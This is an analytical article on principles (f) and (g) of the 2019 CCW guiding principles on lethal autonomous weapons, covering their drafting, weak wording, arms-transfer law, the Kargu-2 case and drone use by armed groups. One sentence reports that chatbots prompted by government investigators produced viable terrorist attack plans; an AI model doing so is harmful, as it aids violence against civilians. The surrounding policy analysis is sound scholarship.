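# Proliferation and terrorist acquisition of autonomous weapons: principles (f) and (g) of the 2019 UN guiding principles

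## The 2019 principles: wording, origin and legal force

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. In November 2019 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed eleven guiding principles on LAWS. Under principle (f), states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider security safeguards, the risk that terrorist groups obtain the weapons, and the risk of proliferation. Proliferation is the spread of a weapon, or of the knowledge and parts needed to make it, to more states or to armed groups. Under principle (g), the technology's risks should be assessed and mitigated from design to deployment.

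The CCW is a 1980 treaty that now has 128 parties. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, by Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen, describes it as an umbrella treaty. Its restrictions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. The parties decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no party objects. Since 2017 they have discussed autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which despite its name is open to every party and also admits observer states, international organisations and campaign groups.

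The GGE also works by consensus, which gives a single delegation considerable influence. The official 2019 session was cut from ten days to seven at Russia's insistence. Later that year, the United States had "human control" removed as a stand-alone phrase from the GGE's report, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin recount in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*.

### From ten principles to eleven

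The list dates from August 2018, when the GGE's chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, put forward a draft report with a set of "possible guiding principles". Delegations bargained hard over it for two days. Acheson (2018), in *Effectuating our intention*, a bulletin of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, complained that some had so many amendments that they "essentially rewrote the document". The talks ended after one o'clock on a Saturday morning, according to Acheson's *Mind the downward spiral* (2018). The resulting text was much shorter than the draft and contained ten principles. Boulanin and colleagues list the points of dispute: whether to call the problems "potential", how prescriptive to be, the place of human rights, definitions, and whether to debate the weapons' supposed benefits. Neither terrorism nor proliferation is on that list, which suggests that negotiators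 argued little over the wording of today's (f).

A year later the GGE dropped the word "possible" and added a principle on human-machine interaction as (c), which moved the proliferation and risk-assessment principles to (f) and (g). Their wording is the same as in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). The CCW's annual conference endorsed the list at its session of 13–15 November 2019, and the official record, the United Nations' *Rapport final* (2019), includes it as Annex III. The other nine principles cover the application of international humanitarian law (IHL, the law governing conduct in armed conflict), human responsibility, human-machine interaction, accountability within a chain of command, legal review of new weapons, the use of the technology to uphold IHL, speaking of machines as if they were human, the protection of peaceful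 uses, and the suitability of the CCW as a framework.

It is harder to establish who wanted terrorism and proliferation in the text, because the summaries of the 2018 sessions attribute these concerns only to "delegations" and name no states. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), which covers the April session, lists "the danger of proliferation to non-state actors" beside an arms race, a lower threshold for using force, and hacking. Some delegations proposed transparency and confidence-building measures to counter this danger. The summary also records a suggestion to involve scientists and companies so that new civilian technology would not reach "illegitimate actors". The full-year report expands the wording to "non-State actors including terrorists".

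### The wording, phrase by phrase

Neither principle specifies who should act. Principle (f) begins "When developing or acquiring new weapons systems" but doesn't identify who is developing or acquiring them. Since only states endorsed the text, the natural reading is that it addresses states, as both buyers and makers. It applies to a company, a university laboratory or a freight agent only if a government requires them to follow it.

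Principle (f) applies only to "developing or acquiring" "new" weapons systems, so it leaves out selling, lending, giving away, storing and scrapping them, as well as any weapons already in the arsenal. The qualifier that follows, "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", has no agreed meaning. In 2018 some delegations thought a working definition essential, while others thought the GGE could do without one. A government can therefore argue that its new munition is merely automated and falls outside the principle.

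Principle (f) then lists four matters to consider. The first, physical security, means guarding factories, depots and convoys. The second, "appropriate non-physical safeguards", includes cyber-security against hacking or "data spoofing", which means feeding a system false data. The French version of the annex mistranslates the original English "data spoofing" as *vol de données*, theft of data. Spoofing can misdirect a weapon that its owner still holds, whereas theft of the software lets somebody else build one, so the French wording is closer to the principle's subject. The third matter is "the risk of acquisition by terrorist groups", but the principle does not specify whose list of terrorist groups applies.

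The fourth is "the risk of proliferation", which the text does not define. Proliferation could mean any spread to another state, which would include every ordinary sale to an ally, or only unwanted spread, which would require specifying whose objections count. Because the wording leaves this open, both states that sell weapons and states that fear their neighbours' purchases could accept it.

The phrase "should be considered" is weak in two ways. "Should" marks a recommendation, and (f) and (g) lack the "must" found in the principles on human responsibility, accountability and legal review. "Considered" sets no required result, so a ministry that identifies and records a serious risk of theft has considered it even if it changes nothing in response.

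Principle (g) is firmer than (f) in one respect, since mitigation measures "should be part of" the cycle of design, development, testing and deployment. A state therefore has to act on a risk as well as notice it. The principle is also broader, covering emerging technologies in "any weapons systems", including a recognition module added to an ordinary remote-controlled drone. But it does not specify which risks to address, so a state may choose among malfunction, civilian harm, hacking, theft and others. It also sets no limit on acceptable risk. Its cycle ends at deployment, although in 2018 the GGE had before it a chart by the chair showing a longer cycle, from political direction before development to assessment after use. Neither cycle includes sale to another state.

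Unlike many arms-control treaties, the two principles also contain no duty to refuse a transfer, no reporting or verification requirements, and no body to check compliance. Two earlier CCW protocols set stricter rules on transfers. The protocol on blinding lasers forbids any transfer of those weapons, and the amended protocol on mines bars the transfer of mines to anyone except a state or an authorised state agency. The 2019 meeting called on parties to file national compliance reports, but these cover the convention and its protocols, not the guiding principles.

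### An export, stage by stage

Suppose a state develops a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area and dives onto a target, and equips it with software that recognises armoured vehicles in camera images. The state's army receives the first batch. Three years later, the manufacturer asks permission to sell 500 to a foreign government.

| Stage | What a conscientious reading of (f) and (g) asks | The least a state could do and still claim to comply |
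|---|---|---|
| Design | List the ways an outsider could get the weapon (theft, capture, resale, copying) and build in obstacles, such as encrypted software and a lock that needs a renewable key | Put a paragraph on risks in the project file |
| Development and testing | Protect source code and training images, including at suppliers; let hostile testers try to hack, spoof and dismantle the munition; fix what they find | Apply the ministry's usual computer-security rules and test for malfunction only |
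| Deployment at home | Guard and count stocks, plan for munitions that land unexploded in enemy hands, and revise the assessment after the first losses | Follow the standing rules for any ammunition |
| Export | Examine the buyer's depots, its record of leakage and its ties to armed groups; demand a promise not to resell and a right to inspect; refuse if the danger remains | Point to the assessment made during development |
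| After delivery | Inspect stocks, withhold software keys if munitions go missing, and warn other states | Nothing |

Principle (f) does not cover the exporter at the point of sale, because the exporter is then neither developing nor acquiring a weapon. It applies to the buyer, which may have less interest in the risk of proliferation. The better reading is that the exporter should consider future buyers from the start of development. A government that develops a weapon with foreign customers in mind can foresee the exports, and it is hard to see what else "the risk of proliferation" would mean at that stage. Even on this reading, the exporter only has to consider the risk. It could approve a sale to an army that loses weapons from its depots, record the problem in its files, and still comply with the wording of (f). Outsiders would have no way of knowing whether the record existed.

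### A political text without treaty force

The principles were adopted as a conference decision, and states have no procedure for ratifying them. A CCW protocol, by contrast, enters into force once twenty states have notified their consent to be bound, and it binds only the states that do so. The introductory paragraph also limits the purpose of the principles, stating that international law and ethical perspectives "should guide the continued work of the Group" and that the principles are "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Some of the eleven restate binding law, such as the duty to review the legality of new weapons, which comes from article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. That review covers whether the use of a weapon would be unlawful, not who else might acquire it. Principle (f) addresses that risk, but no comparable treaty rule within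 the CCW supports it.

Within weeks, Article 36, the British organisation named after the same article, published a line-by-line critique by Richard Moyes. *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019) dismisses (f) as a general requirement for states to manage access to their weapons, with some "high-tech" issues added, which could apply to any weapons system. That is a fair description of the text, but it is less damaging as an objection, since all weapons need to be guarded. The main weakness of (f) is that it addresses a risk particular to these weapons, that a thief can copy their software without taking the weapon, only through a parenthetical mention of cyber-security.

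Moyes also called the mention of "terrorist groups" in a CCW document a "retrograde step". The argument is that all parties to a conflict can commit crimes of terror, and that a political label does not belong in a body of law that regulates conduct. The Security Council, however, had used the label in binding resolutions long before 2019. The objection still has some force, because a text that singles out terrorists draws attention away from weapons leaking to armed groups that no government has listed as terrorist, and from governments that deliberately arm such groups.

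The commentary is more favourable to principle (g). It says the principle contains little about autonomy, but interprets its loose wording as a general commitment to assess risks, independent of any treaty. Such assessments could cover unpredictability within a system and harms that accumulate over many attacks, which IHL does not capture. Moyes thought (g) was perhaps the only principle that made room for productive discussion.

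Another complaint was about how France and Germany presented the principles. The two countries had earlier proposed a political declaration as a compromise between a treaty and no action. It was to affirm that humans make the final decisions on the use of force and keep control over autonomous weapons. In 2019 they presented the eleven principles as part of such a declaration, through a diplomatic grouping called the Alliance for Multilateralism. Article 36 objected that this let them say they had kept their word while the content stayed the same. The covering text does go beyond the principles at one point, where it calls for the production, use and transfer of such weapons to be "firmly grounded in International Law and state-control". Principles (f) and (g) do not mention transfer.

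There is also a respectable case that the principles matter. In 2018 delegations called them an "early harvest" that they could update as work progressed and that people outside the CCW could use. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) reports that delegations were discussing how to put the principles into practice at national level, and that some wanted to build a declaration of non-binding commitments, and perhaps a code of conduct, on them. The mandate for 2020 and 2021 required the GGE to take the principles into account and allowed it to develop them. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all took part in the meeting that endorsed the principles, so a diplomat who asks any of these governments how it keeps autonomous weapons from terrorists can cite a text that it accepted.

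That is a modest gain, and its value depends on the answers, which some states began to give in national commentaries from 2020. It did not bring a treaty closer in the short run. The Arms Control Association reported that states at the same November meeting could not agree to begin a formal process towards a legal instrument. In 2026, when the GGE had a set of elements for a possible instrument before it, the International Committee of the Red Cross was still making proposals for a "future legally binding instrument" in a working paper (ICRC, 2026).

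### The rules on transfers and terrorism in 2019

A state that exported the munition in the example already had legal duties in 2019, depending on which agreements it had joined. The most detailed are in the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which had a little over a hundred parties in 2019. Article 6 forbids a transfer that would violate a Security Council arms embargo, or one that the state knows would be used to commit genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If article 6 does not forbid the export, article 7 requires the exporter to assess, among other things, whether the arms could help someone commit a serious violation of IHL or an offence under the terrorism conventions it has joined. The exporter must consider measures to reduce the risk, and must refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains. Article 11 requires it to assess the risk of diversion as well, meaning that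 a lawfully made or transferred weapon passes to an unauthorised holder. It can respond to that risk by, for example, refusing to authorise the sale.

Article 7 therefore sets a point at which the hypothetical exporter must refuse, which principle (f) does not. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty also file annual reports on their exports and imports. The treaty's list of arms includes combat aircraft and missiles, which covers larger armed drones, but small short-range models are borderline cases and the text does not mention software. Russia never signed the treaty, the United States announced in 2019 that it would not ratify, India did not join, Israel had signed without ratifying, and China joined only in 2020. All five had endorsed the CCW principles, so principle (f) extends to states that the treaty did not bind. Principle (f) also applies during development, years before anyone requests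 an export licence.

Security Council resolution 1373, adopted in September 2001 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, binds every UN member. States must refrain from any active or passive support for those involved in terrorist acts, including by "eliminating the supply of weapons to terrorists". The Council set up a Counter-Terrorism Committee to monitor the resolution and asked states to report to it. The ban on deliberate supply is broad and strong, but the resolution sets no standard for securing depots or protecting source code, and it does not cover sales between governments unless the weapons end up with terrorists.

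Resolution 2370, of August 2017, repeats that duty and specifically mentions unmanned aircraft systems and their components. Most of what it adds urges or encourages states to act. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, published technical guidelines for implementing the resolution, with a part on "upstream measures" to keep improvised explosive devices and their components from terrorists.

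The export-control regimes are voluntary groups of supplier states that agree on common lists and apply them through national law. Each member makes its own licensing decisions. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which had 42 members in 2019, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its munitions list includes military drones and software specially designed for military use, and members exchange information on certain transfers and refusals. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which had 35 members, applies a strong presumption of denial to rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, and lighter controls to a range of less capable systems and components. Its thresholds are based on range and payload, so a small loitering munition can be fully autonomous and still fall outside the strictest category. Russia, the United States and India belonged to both regimes. China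 and Israel, both exporters of armed drones, belonged to neither, although Israel applied the lists through its own law.

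## How autonomous weapons could spread, and what was seen from 2017 to 2026

In November 2017, as the GGE held its first session in Geneva, campaigners released *Slaughterbots*, a short film funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of new technology. In the film, a company director shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies to it and sets off an explosive charge. Terrorists then obtain the drones and carry out mass killings. The film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018, according to the monograph *Drone Swarms*. Nine months after the film's release, the GGE included terrorist acquisition in its first list of principles.

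Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had the idea for the film and explained its purpose in an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Russell argued that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". The size of an attack with piloted drones depends on how many people take part, but software removes that limit, just as it lets Google serve a billion customers without a billion employees. Russell thought the weapons in the film needed good engineering but no research breakthroughs, and guessed that a wartime crash programme could mass-produce them in under two years.

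Russell did not expect a treaty to keep every such weapon from terrorists. Russell's model was the Chemical Weapons Convention, which keeps large quantities of chemical agents off the market even though anyone can find recipes for them. Russell also conceded that a group with only a few dozen drones "may as well have human pilots".

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had led the working group behind the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. Scharre replied to the film that December in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. The reply's opening, reprinted in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), grants that the film works as propaganda but rejects it as an argument for a ban. Scharre said the film relied on four assumptions, quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018): that governments will mass-produce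 tiny lethal drones, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. Scharre rated these "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful" and thought chicken wire could stop the film's drones, but accepted that the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was "already too ubiquitous to stop".

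Russell and three co-authors answered point by point in the same magazine in January 2018. Russell had already told Crowder that a naval laser then in service could shoot down one fairly large drone at a time but would probably fail against a big swarm. In a closing piece, excerpted by CNAS (2018), Scharre wrote that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible but disagreed about how people and institutions would react. Scharre noted that in the previous few weeks armed groups had attacked a Russian air base in Syria with 13 home-made drones and an oil tanker in the Red Sea with three remote-controlled boats, and predicted more such attacks.

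That prediction proved correct. Two of Scharre's four objections concern military production and stockpiles, and they are much weaker if a group can convert civilian drones by itself, as Scharre accepted. The real disagreement was over whether a group that can make one crude weapon could ever launch thousands.

### Piloted drones, terminal guidance and self-selection

Press reports often use "AI drone" or "autonomous drone" for weapons that work quite differently. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone warfare researcher, complained in Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) that the term "autonomous weapon" covers "an incredibly broad scale of different things". The most useful distinction is whether a person or the weapon picks the target.

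| Weapon | Who picks the target | Who steers at the end | Effect of jamming the radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | A person watching video | The same person | The pilot loses control |
| Drone with terminal guidance | A person watching video | Software | Little, once the software has taken over |
| Weapon that selects its own targets | Software, working from a description or stored images | Software | Little after launch |

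Only the weapon in the last row fits the CCW's description of LAWS. A person chooses where a drone that flies to preset coordinates will hit, though the drone may look autonomous. The drones that struck Saudi oil facilities in 2019 were probably of this type, according to Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*. Some weapons also have more than one mode, so an investigator can identify the model from the wreckage without learning whether a person or the weapon picked the target.

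### Five routes to new owners

The most visible route is export, which is the main focus of the rules on arms transfers. A state can also arm a group deliberately. *On the Horizon*, a 2025 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, traces Hezbollah's drone programme to Iran, whose officials have acknowledged sharing the technology. In Sudan, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026), the army gets drone technology from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, while networks linked to the United Arab Emirates supply the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. The Emirates deny arming the group. Armed groups also help one another. ADF Magazine reports that Yemen's Houthis are working with al-Shabaab and the Islamic State's Somali branch on drones.

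A diverted weapon can help a group even when it no longer flies. According to *On the Horizon*, Hamas probably learned from Israeli drones that crashed or that its fighters shot down.

An intruder or a disloyal employee can also steal a weapon's software, and the owner, who still has the original, may never notice.

Finally, a group can adapt civilian technology. The Islamic State did this on a large scale between 2014 and 2018 without a state sponsor, using ordinary businesses as fronts for its purchases. In a UNIDIR report on Myanmar, *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, Bata and Figueiredo (2026) attribute the rapid spread of drones there to commercial parts, open-source knowledge, improvised production and loose networks in which groups share what they learn.

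The safeguards in principle (f), guarded depots and secure networks, protect against diversion and software theft. They do not stop a government from deliberately arming a group, or a group from starting with a shop-bought drone, which are the two routes with the most evidence.

Software is harder to control than hardware because copies cost almost nothing, cross borders without a customs check, and can't be recalled or counted. Much of it is also civilian in origin. Software that follows a cyclist for a film crew does much of what a weapon needs to follow a person. Russell (2022), in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, saw no practical way to stop such code from spreading once someone had adapted it for killing, and concluded that governments should regulate the drones themselves. Under his proposal, manufacturers would check who their customers are and build in kill switches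 and limits on where a drone can fly, while intelligence agencies would watch for bulk purchases.

Russell cites as precedents the rules on nuclear material and industrial chemicals, which few people buy. Drones are consumer products, so controls on them would have to allow an enormous legitimate trade. Such controls make more sense as limits on quantity. Russell accepts that nothing obvious would stop people from making small numbers of weapons at home. He sees the real danger in attacks with very large numbers of weapons, which would require purchases that a seller or an intelligence agency could notice.

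### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known report of a weapon selecting its own targets in combat comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo for the Security Council. The Panel described a 2020 offensive by forces of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord in Tripoli against those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish attack drone, had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Panel said these autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

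The Panel's text doesn't establish that a machine had chosen to kill a person, though many news reports treated this as the first such case. The "or" leaves open which weapon attacked the convoys. The passage identifies no particular strike in which a Kargu-2 picked its own target, and the word "programmed" describes what the weapon could do without showing which mode the operators used. The Kargu-2 can work both autonomously and manually (KPBS, 2021). The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out that the report also does not state with certainty that such a weapon killed anyone. The Panel's next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but these were to Haftar's air-defence systems, and the Panel attributes them to ordinary armed drones and autonomous weapons together.

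The manufacturer's statements are of little help, because a company has a commercial reason to exaggerate autonomy before a sale and a legal reason to play it down after a UN investigation. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer denied the drone could strike autonomously, but Russell quotes an earlier claim of "autonomous hit" capability for the same line of drones.

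The Panel was definite about the transfer, listing the Kargu-2, under the date of 27 May 2020, among the embargo violations for which Turkey was responsible. Turkey is a party to the CCW, whose members had endorsed principle (f) six months earlier. The recipients were fighting for a recognised government, although Russell cites the case as a delivery to non-state actors. The case is therefore good evidence that a state will break an embargo to arm an ally with such a weapon, but not that terrorists have acquired one.

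### Armed groups and their drones

In *A Plague of Locusts?*, Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek (2022) studied how terrorists might use several drones at once. They reviewed research on terrorist innovation, suicide bombing, air power, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism, then assessed the threat based on the motives and capabilities of possible attackers. They did not build a dataset of attacks.

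*Swarming Terror* (2022) concludes that a group can buy many drones quite easily but will struggle to fly them. It cites an estimate that a pilot's chance of completing a mission drops sharply beyond about four drones at once. At that rate, fifty drones need about thirteen pilots, and most terrorist cells have only a handful of members. Software that coordinates the drones would reduce the number of pilots needed, but it requires skills well beyond ordinary flying. Affordable drones also carry only a few pounds, so a truck bomb may be more effective for a group that wants mass casualties.

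This argument about what limits such attacks is careful, but without data on attacks it cannot establish how likely they are. The skill needed may also have fallen since 2022. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office prompted four leading chatbots and obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told Juelich that they began using AI years ago. But an attack plan is still far from working swarm software. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to help extremists mainly with propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning.

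The broadest count of actual use comes from Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), which records political violence worldwide. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counts 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in attacks in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. Groups operated drones in at least 17 countries that year. The 469 groups include militias, gangs and drug cartels as well as insurgents, so the count covers much more than the "terrorist groups" of principle (f).

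In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, as cited in The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333 in the same years. Because the two counts for 2025 differ by more than a factor of two, the upward trend is more reliable than the totals. Analysts recorded nearly 60 drone attacks by African insurgents in 2025, almost triple the number for 2024, according to ADF Magazine, and two groups based in Mali carried out more than half of them. One of them, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM, accounts for more than 100 cases of drone violence in three years, according to The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026). Even so, *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) places more than 90 per cent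 of drone attacks by non-state actors in the Middle East and North Africa.

None of these figures measures autonomy. As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a non-state group using a weapon that selected its own target. *On the Horizon* treats AI-assisted targeting by terrorists as a future danger and finds that, apart from the Houthis' long-range drones, most groups still work much as the Islamic State did in 2015–2017. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no single attack has involved such a weapon, because an investigator would normally have to recover the software or question the operators to know whether the weapon or a person picked the target. It is better evidence that no group has launched a mass attack like the one in *Slaughterbots*, because such an attack would have been noticed.

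### Scale and autonomy in Ukraine

States have moved much faster, above all in Ukraine. In July 2026, President Zelensky said Ukraine was producing 10 million drones a year and aimed to produce 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) attributes the figure in its title to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister. Both figures come from politicians with an interest in showing success. They cover drones of every kind and do not show what share have AI guidance or how much adding it costs.

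There is less evidence on how Ukraine's drones choose targets. In November 2024 Undark reported that autonomous drones there could target people, but a human still directed them to do so, which makes them closer to terminal guidance than to selecting their own targets. By August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots was telling governments that armies were deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) does not specify whether soldiers or software chose the targets there.

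The states that make or buy such weapons are similarly hard to count. *Drone Swarms* refers only to "numerous states" with an interest in swarms. Any exact number would depend on whether weapons with terminal guidance count as autonomous, and the CCW principles do not require governments to declare what they own.

The war also spreads knowledge without transferring weapons. In June 2025 Ukraine damaged or destroyed dozens of Russian aircraft in Operation Spiderweb. *Moving Targets*, another article from the Combating Terrorism Center, emphasises that the operation relied on commercial hardware and software that anyone can obtain. A group that studies the footage learns which methods work, and securing Ukrainian weapons depots cannot prevent that.

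### Whether armed groups need autonomy

The main objection to worrying about terrorists with autonomous weapons is that terrorists are already effective without them. Events have since supported Russell's concession about pilots. Hundreds of groups have started using drones, and the rise in their attacks has not depended on software that picks targets.

Autonomy resists jamming, but this gives a group only a weak reason to let software choose the victim. It is a better reason to want terminal guidance, which solves much of the problem because the software takes over near the target, where jamming is often strongest. In Libya, a Turkish electronic-warfare system neutralised Haftar's armed drones and small surveillance drones, according to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. Ukrainian forces avoid jamming while keeping the pilot by using drones that trail a cable and so have no radio signal to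 jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that these now make up 70 per cent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. They are an imperfect substitute for autonomy, because the cable restricts where a drone can fly and each drone still occupies a pilot.

The argument from manpower is stronger. Terrorist networks split into small cells to avoid detection, which makes it hard to coordinate many pilots, and The Strategist's *Terrorists are adapting to new drone technology. Australia must follow* argues that autonomy removes this limitation. The advocacy site *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* goes further and argues that the harm would depend only on the number of weapons, since one person could activate them all. However, a few people can already send many drones at a building or a fuel depot by entering its coordinates, so weapons that select their own targets add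 something only when the targets move, as people and vehicles do.

A small cell that wants to kill many people in the open or hunt one person therefore has the most to gain from autonomous weapons. Russell points out that an attacker hunting one person has a further advantage, because without a communication link defenders have no signal to trace back to the attacker. An insurgent army with hundreds of fighters to train as pilots has much less reason to acquire autonomous weapons.

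It may also be a short step from terminal guidance to drones that select their own targets, since a drone that can follow a chosen vehicle already has some of the software it would need to look for one. Russell worried that groups could make piloted weapons autonomous with a software change, and proposed that manufacturers keep the firing mechanism separate from the onboard computer. This would be one way to apply principle (g) at the design stage, but it would not affect drones that armed groups build themselves.

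## What states said and did about the two principles, 2020 to mid-2024

The principles did not require governments to report how they implemented them. In early 2020 the GGE's chair, the Latvian ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš, partly filled that gap by inviting written comments on the "operationalization of the guiding principles at the national level". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) quoted the request in its reply and said the principles were never meant to be an end in themselves.

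The pandemic made these commentaries the main record of the year. According to Bruun (2021) in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Russia wanted to postpone all talks until delegates could meet in person. Russia stayed away from the September session, which delegates could attend in Geneva or by video, and later insisted that the session had "no official status", according to Human Rights Watch (2021). The GGE cancelled its November session and issued no report for 2020.

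### What governments wrote in 2020

Bruun counts 26 states that contributed, some of them jointly. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists commentaries from the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and Cuba, among others, but no individual commentary from India or Pakistan. The research network iPRAW, which studies the regulation of autonomous weapons, added a six-page *Commentary on the GGE's Guiding Principles, September 2020* (2020).

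The United States commented on each principle in its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020). In a two-sentence comment on (f), it accepted that responsible development involves matters outside IHL and cited Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires "safeties, anti-tamper mechanisms, and information assurance" to limit the consequences if a weapon attacks the wrong target or unauthorised parties take control of it. Anti-tamper mechanisms make it harder to open a captured weapon and copy or alter its software, which helps guard against one route of proliferation. The comment contains no measure specifically against terrorist acquisition or the spread of the weapons to other states. The United States also offered the GGE eight draft conclusions on human responsibility and seven good practices for legal reviews, but nothing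 to adopt under (f).

The American commentary is more ambitious on (g). It describes risk assessment as a way to weigh a technology's benefits against its dangers and to adjust the design as research continues. The United States also asks the GGE to expand the list of risks and remedies in its 2019 report. That list links the two principles by including proliferation and terrorist acquisition among the risks that states should consider as appropriate. However, its remedies are testing, legal review, clear controls, training, doctrine and rules of engagement, which can prevent accidents and unlawful attacks but do little to stop theft or resale.

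The following table shows where eight governments stood. It draws on the American commentary, Bruun's account of the September session, and two sources on Germany and Brazil that are introduced below.

| Government | Measure or concern closest to (f) or (g) | View on a treaty in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anti-tamper mechanisms and information security; a GGE catalogue of risks | Against |
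| Australia | Risk assessments, training and legal advisers | Against |
| Finland | Risk assessments, training and legal advisers | Considered the principles ready for national use |
| France | National use of the principles | Against opening negotiations at that point |
| Germany | Rigorous testing and training of users | Saw value in combining prohibitions with positive duties |
| Israel | Stressed military and humanitarian benefits | Against |
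| Brazil | Considered existing law inadequate | For a new CCW protocol |
| Pakistan | Feared that states with such weapons would go to war more readily | For, with the Non-Aligned Movement |

Of the measures in the table, only the American ones directly protect a weapon from outsiders. Australia and Finland proposed risk assessments to deal with unpredictable weapons and support compliance with IHL, a narrower purpose than the wording of (g) allows. Germany intended its testing and training to strengthen accountability.

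Other commentaries contain measures that could serve (f), although states proposed them to preserve human control. Minor (2020), in *‘Autonomous’ weapons*, a survey for the organisation Article 36, counted at least 14 commentaries that suggested technical features such as a communication link, recall, supervision or self-destruction. A munition that destroys itself after missing its target leaves less for an armed group to recover, if the mechanism works and nobody disables it. Minor warned against relying on "mainly imagined technical fixes" and wanted states to agree on general rules for human control before discussing devices.

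Minor's survey doesn't mention proliferation or terrorists. That is weak evidence of what governments neglected, because the survey was selective and served an argument for banning weapons that target people. The chair's own paper is better evidence, since its purpose was to collect whatever the contributions had in common. Kārkliņš published it shortly before the September session, by which time Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia had taken over as chair. It identified six points of agreement:

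- IHL applies to the weapons.
- The guiding principles apply throughout a weapon's life cycle.
- The GGE needs to work out what type and extent of human control the law requires.
- States need national measures to ensure lawful use.
- Legal reviews must take account of the technology's special features.
- The CCW is the right forum.

Neither terrorist acquisition nor proliferation is among them. The point about the life cycle could still support principle (f), because the life cycle includes storage, sale and disposal. But Bruun notes that states disagreed about the status of the principles. Finland and France thought governments could start applying them, while the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, wanted more work on them first.

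### Whether the risk of spread calls for new rules

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States argued in 2020 that existing IHL could deal with autonomous weapons. A reasonable case can be made that existing law can also deal with their proliferation. Since 2008 the European Union's Common Position on arms exports has required member states to consider, before they license a sale, whether the equipment might reach terrorist organisations and whether the buyer might reverse-engineer it. Member states also notify one another of refusals, so that a rejected buyer can't try another member state unnoticed. Israel's 2007 export law requires licences for military know-how as well as hardware. Both systems tie the risk assessment to a decision that an official has to make, which principle (f) doesn't do.

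Licensing, however, does not stop a transfer that the exporting government wants, as Turkey did with the Kargu-2 in Libya. Outsiders also struggle to check how carefully a government assesses a risk. Chile and Switzerland complained in 2020 about the lack of transparency in national weapons reviews, and in 2022 Canada supported sharing more information about them. An assessment under (f) would be at least as hard to check, since it would describe weaknesses that a government has good reason to keep secret.

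The Non-Aligned Movement warned of proliferation to non-state actors, hacking and arms races, and it wanted a legally binding instrument. Proliferation is a reason for such an instrument, because under national controls a doubtful buyer needs only one willing producer. The producers that refuse lose a sale, and the buyer still gets the weapon. Common rules would reduce the incentive to make such sales, and a ban on production would also leave fewer weapons to steal or copy. Pakistan's delegate added a concern about states themselves, arguing that a government will be more willing to fight if its own soldiers are not at risk. Export controls cannot address this concern, because they leave the weapons with the states that already make them.

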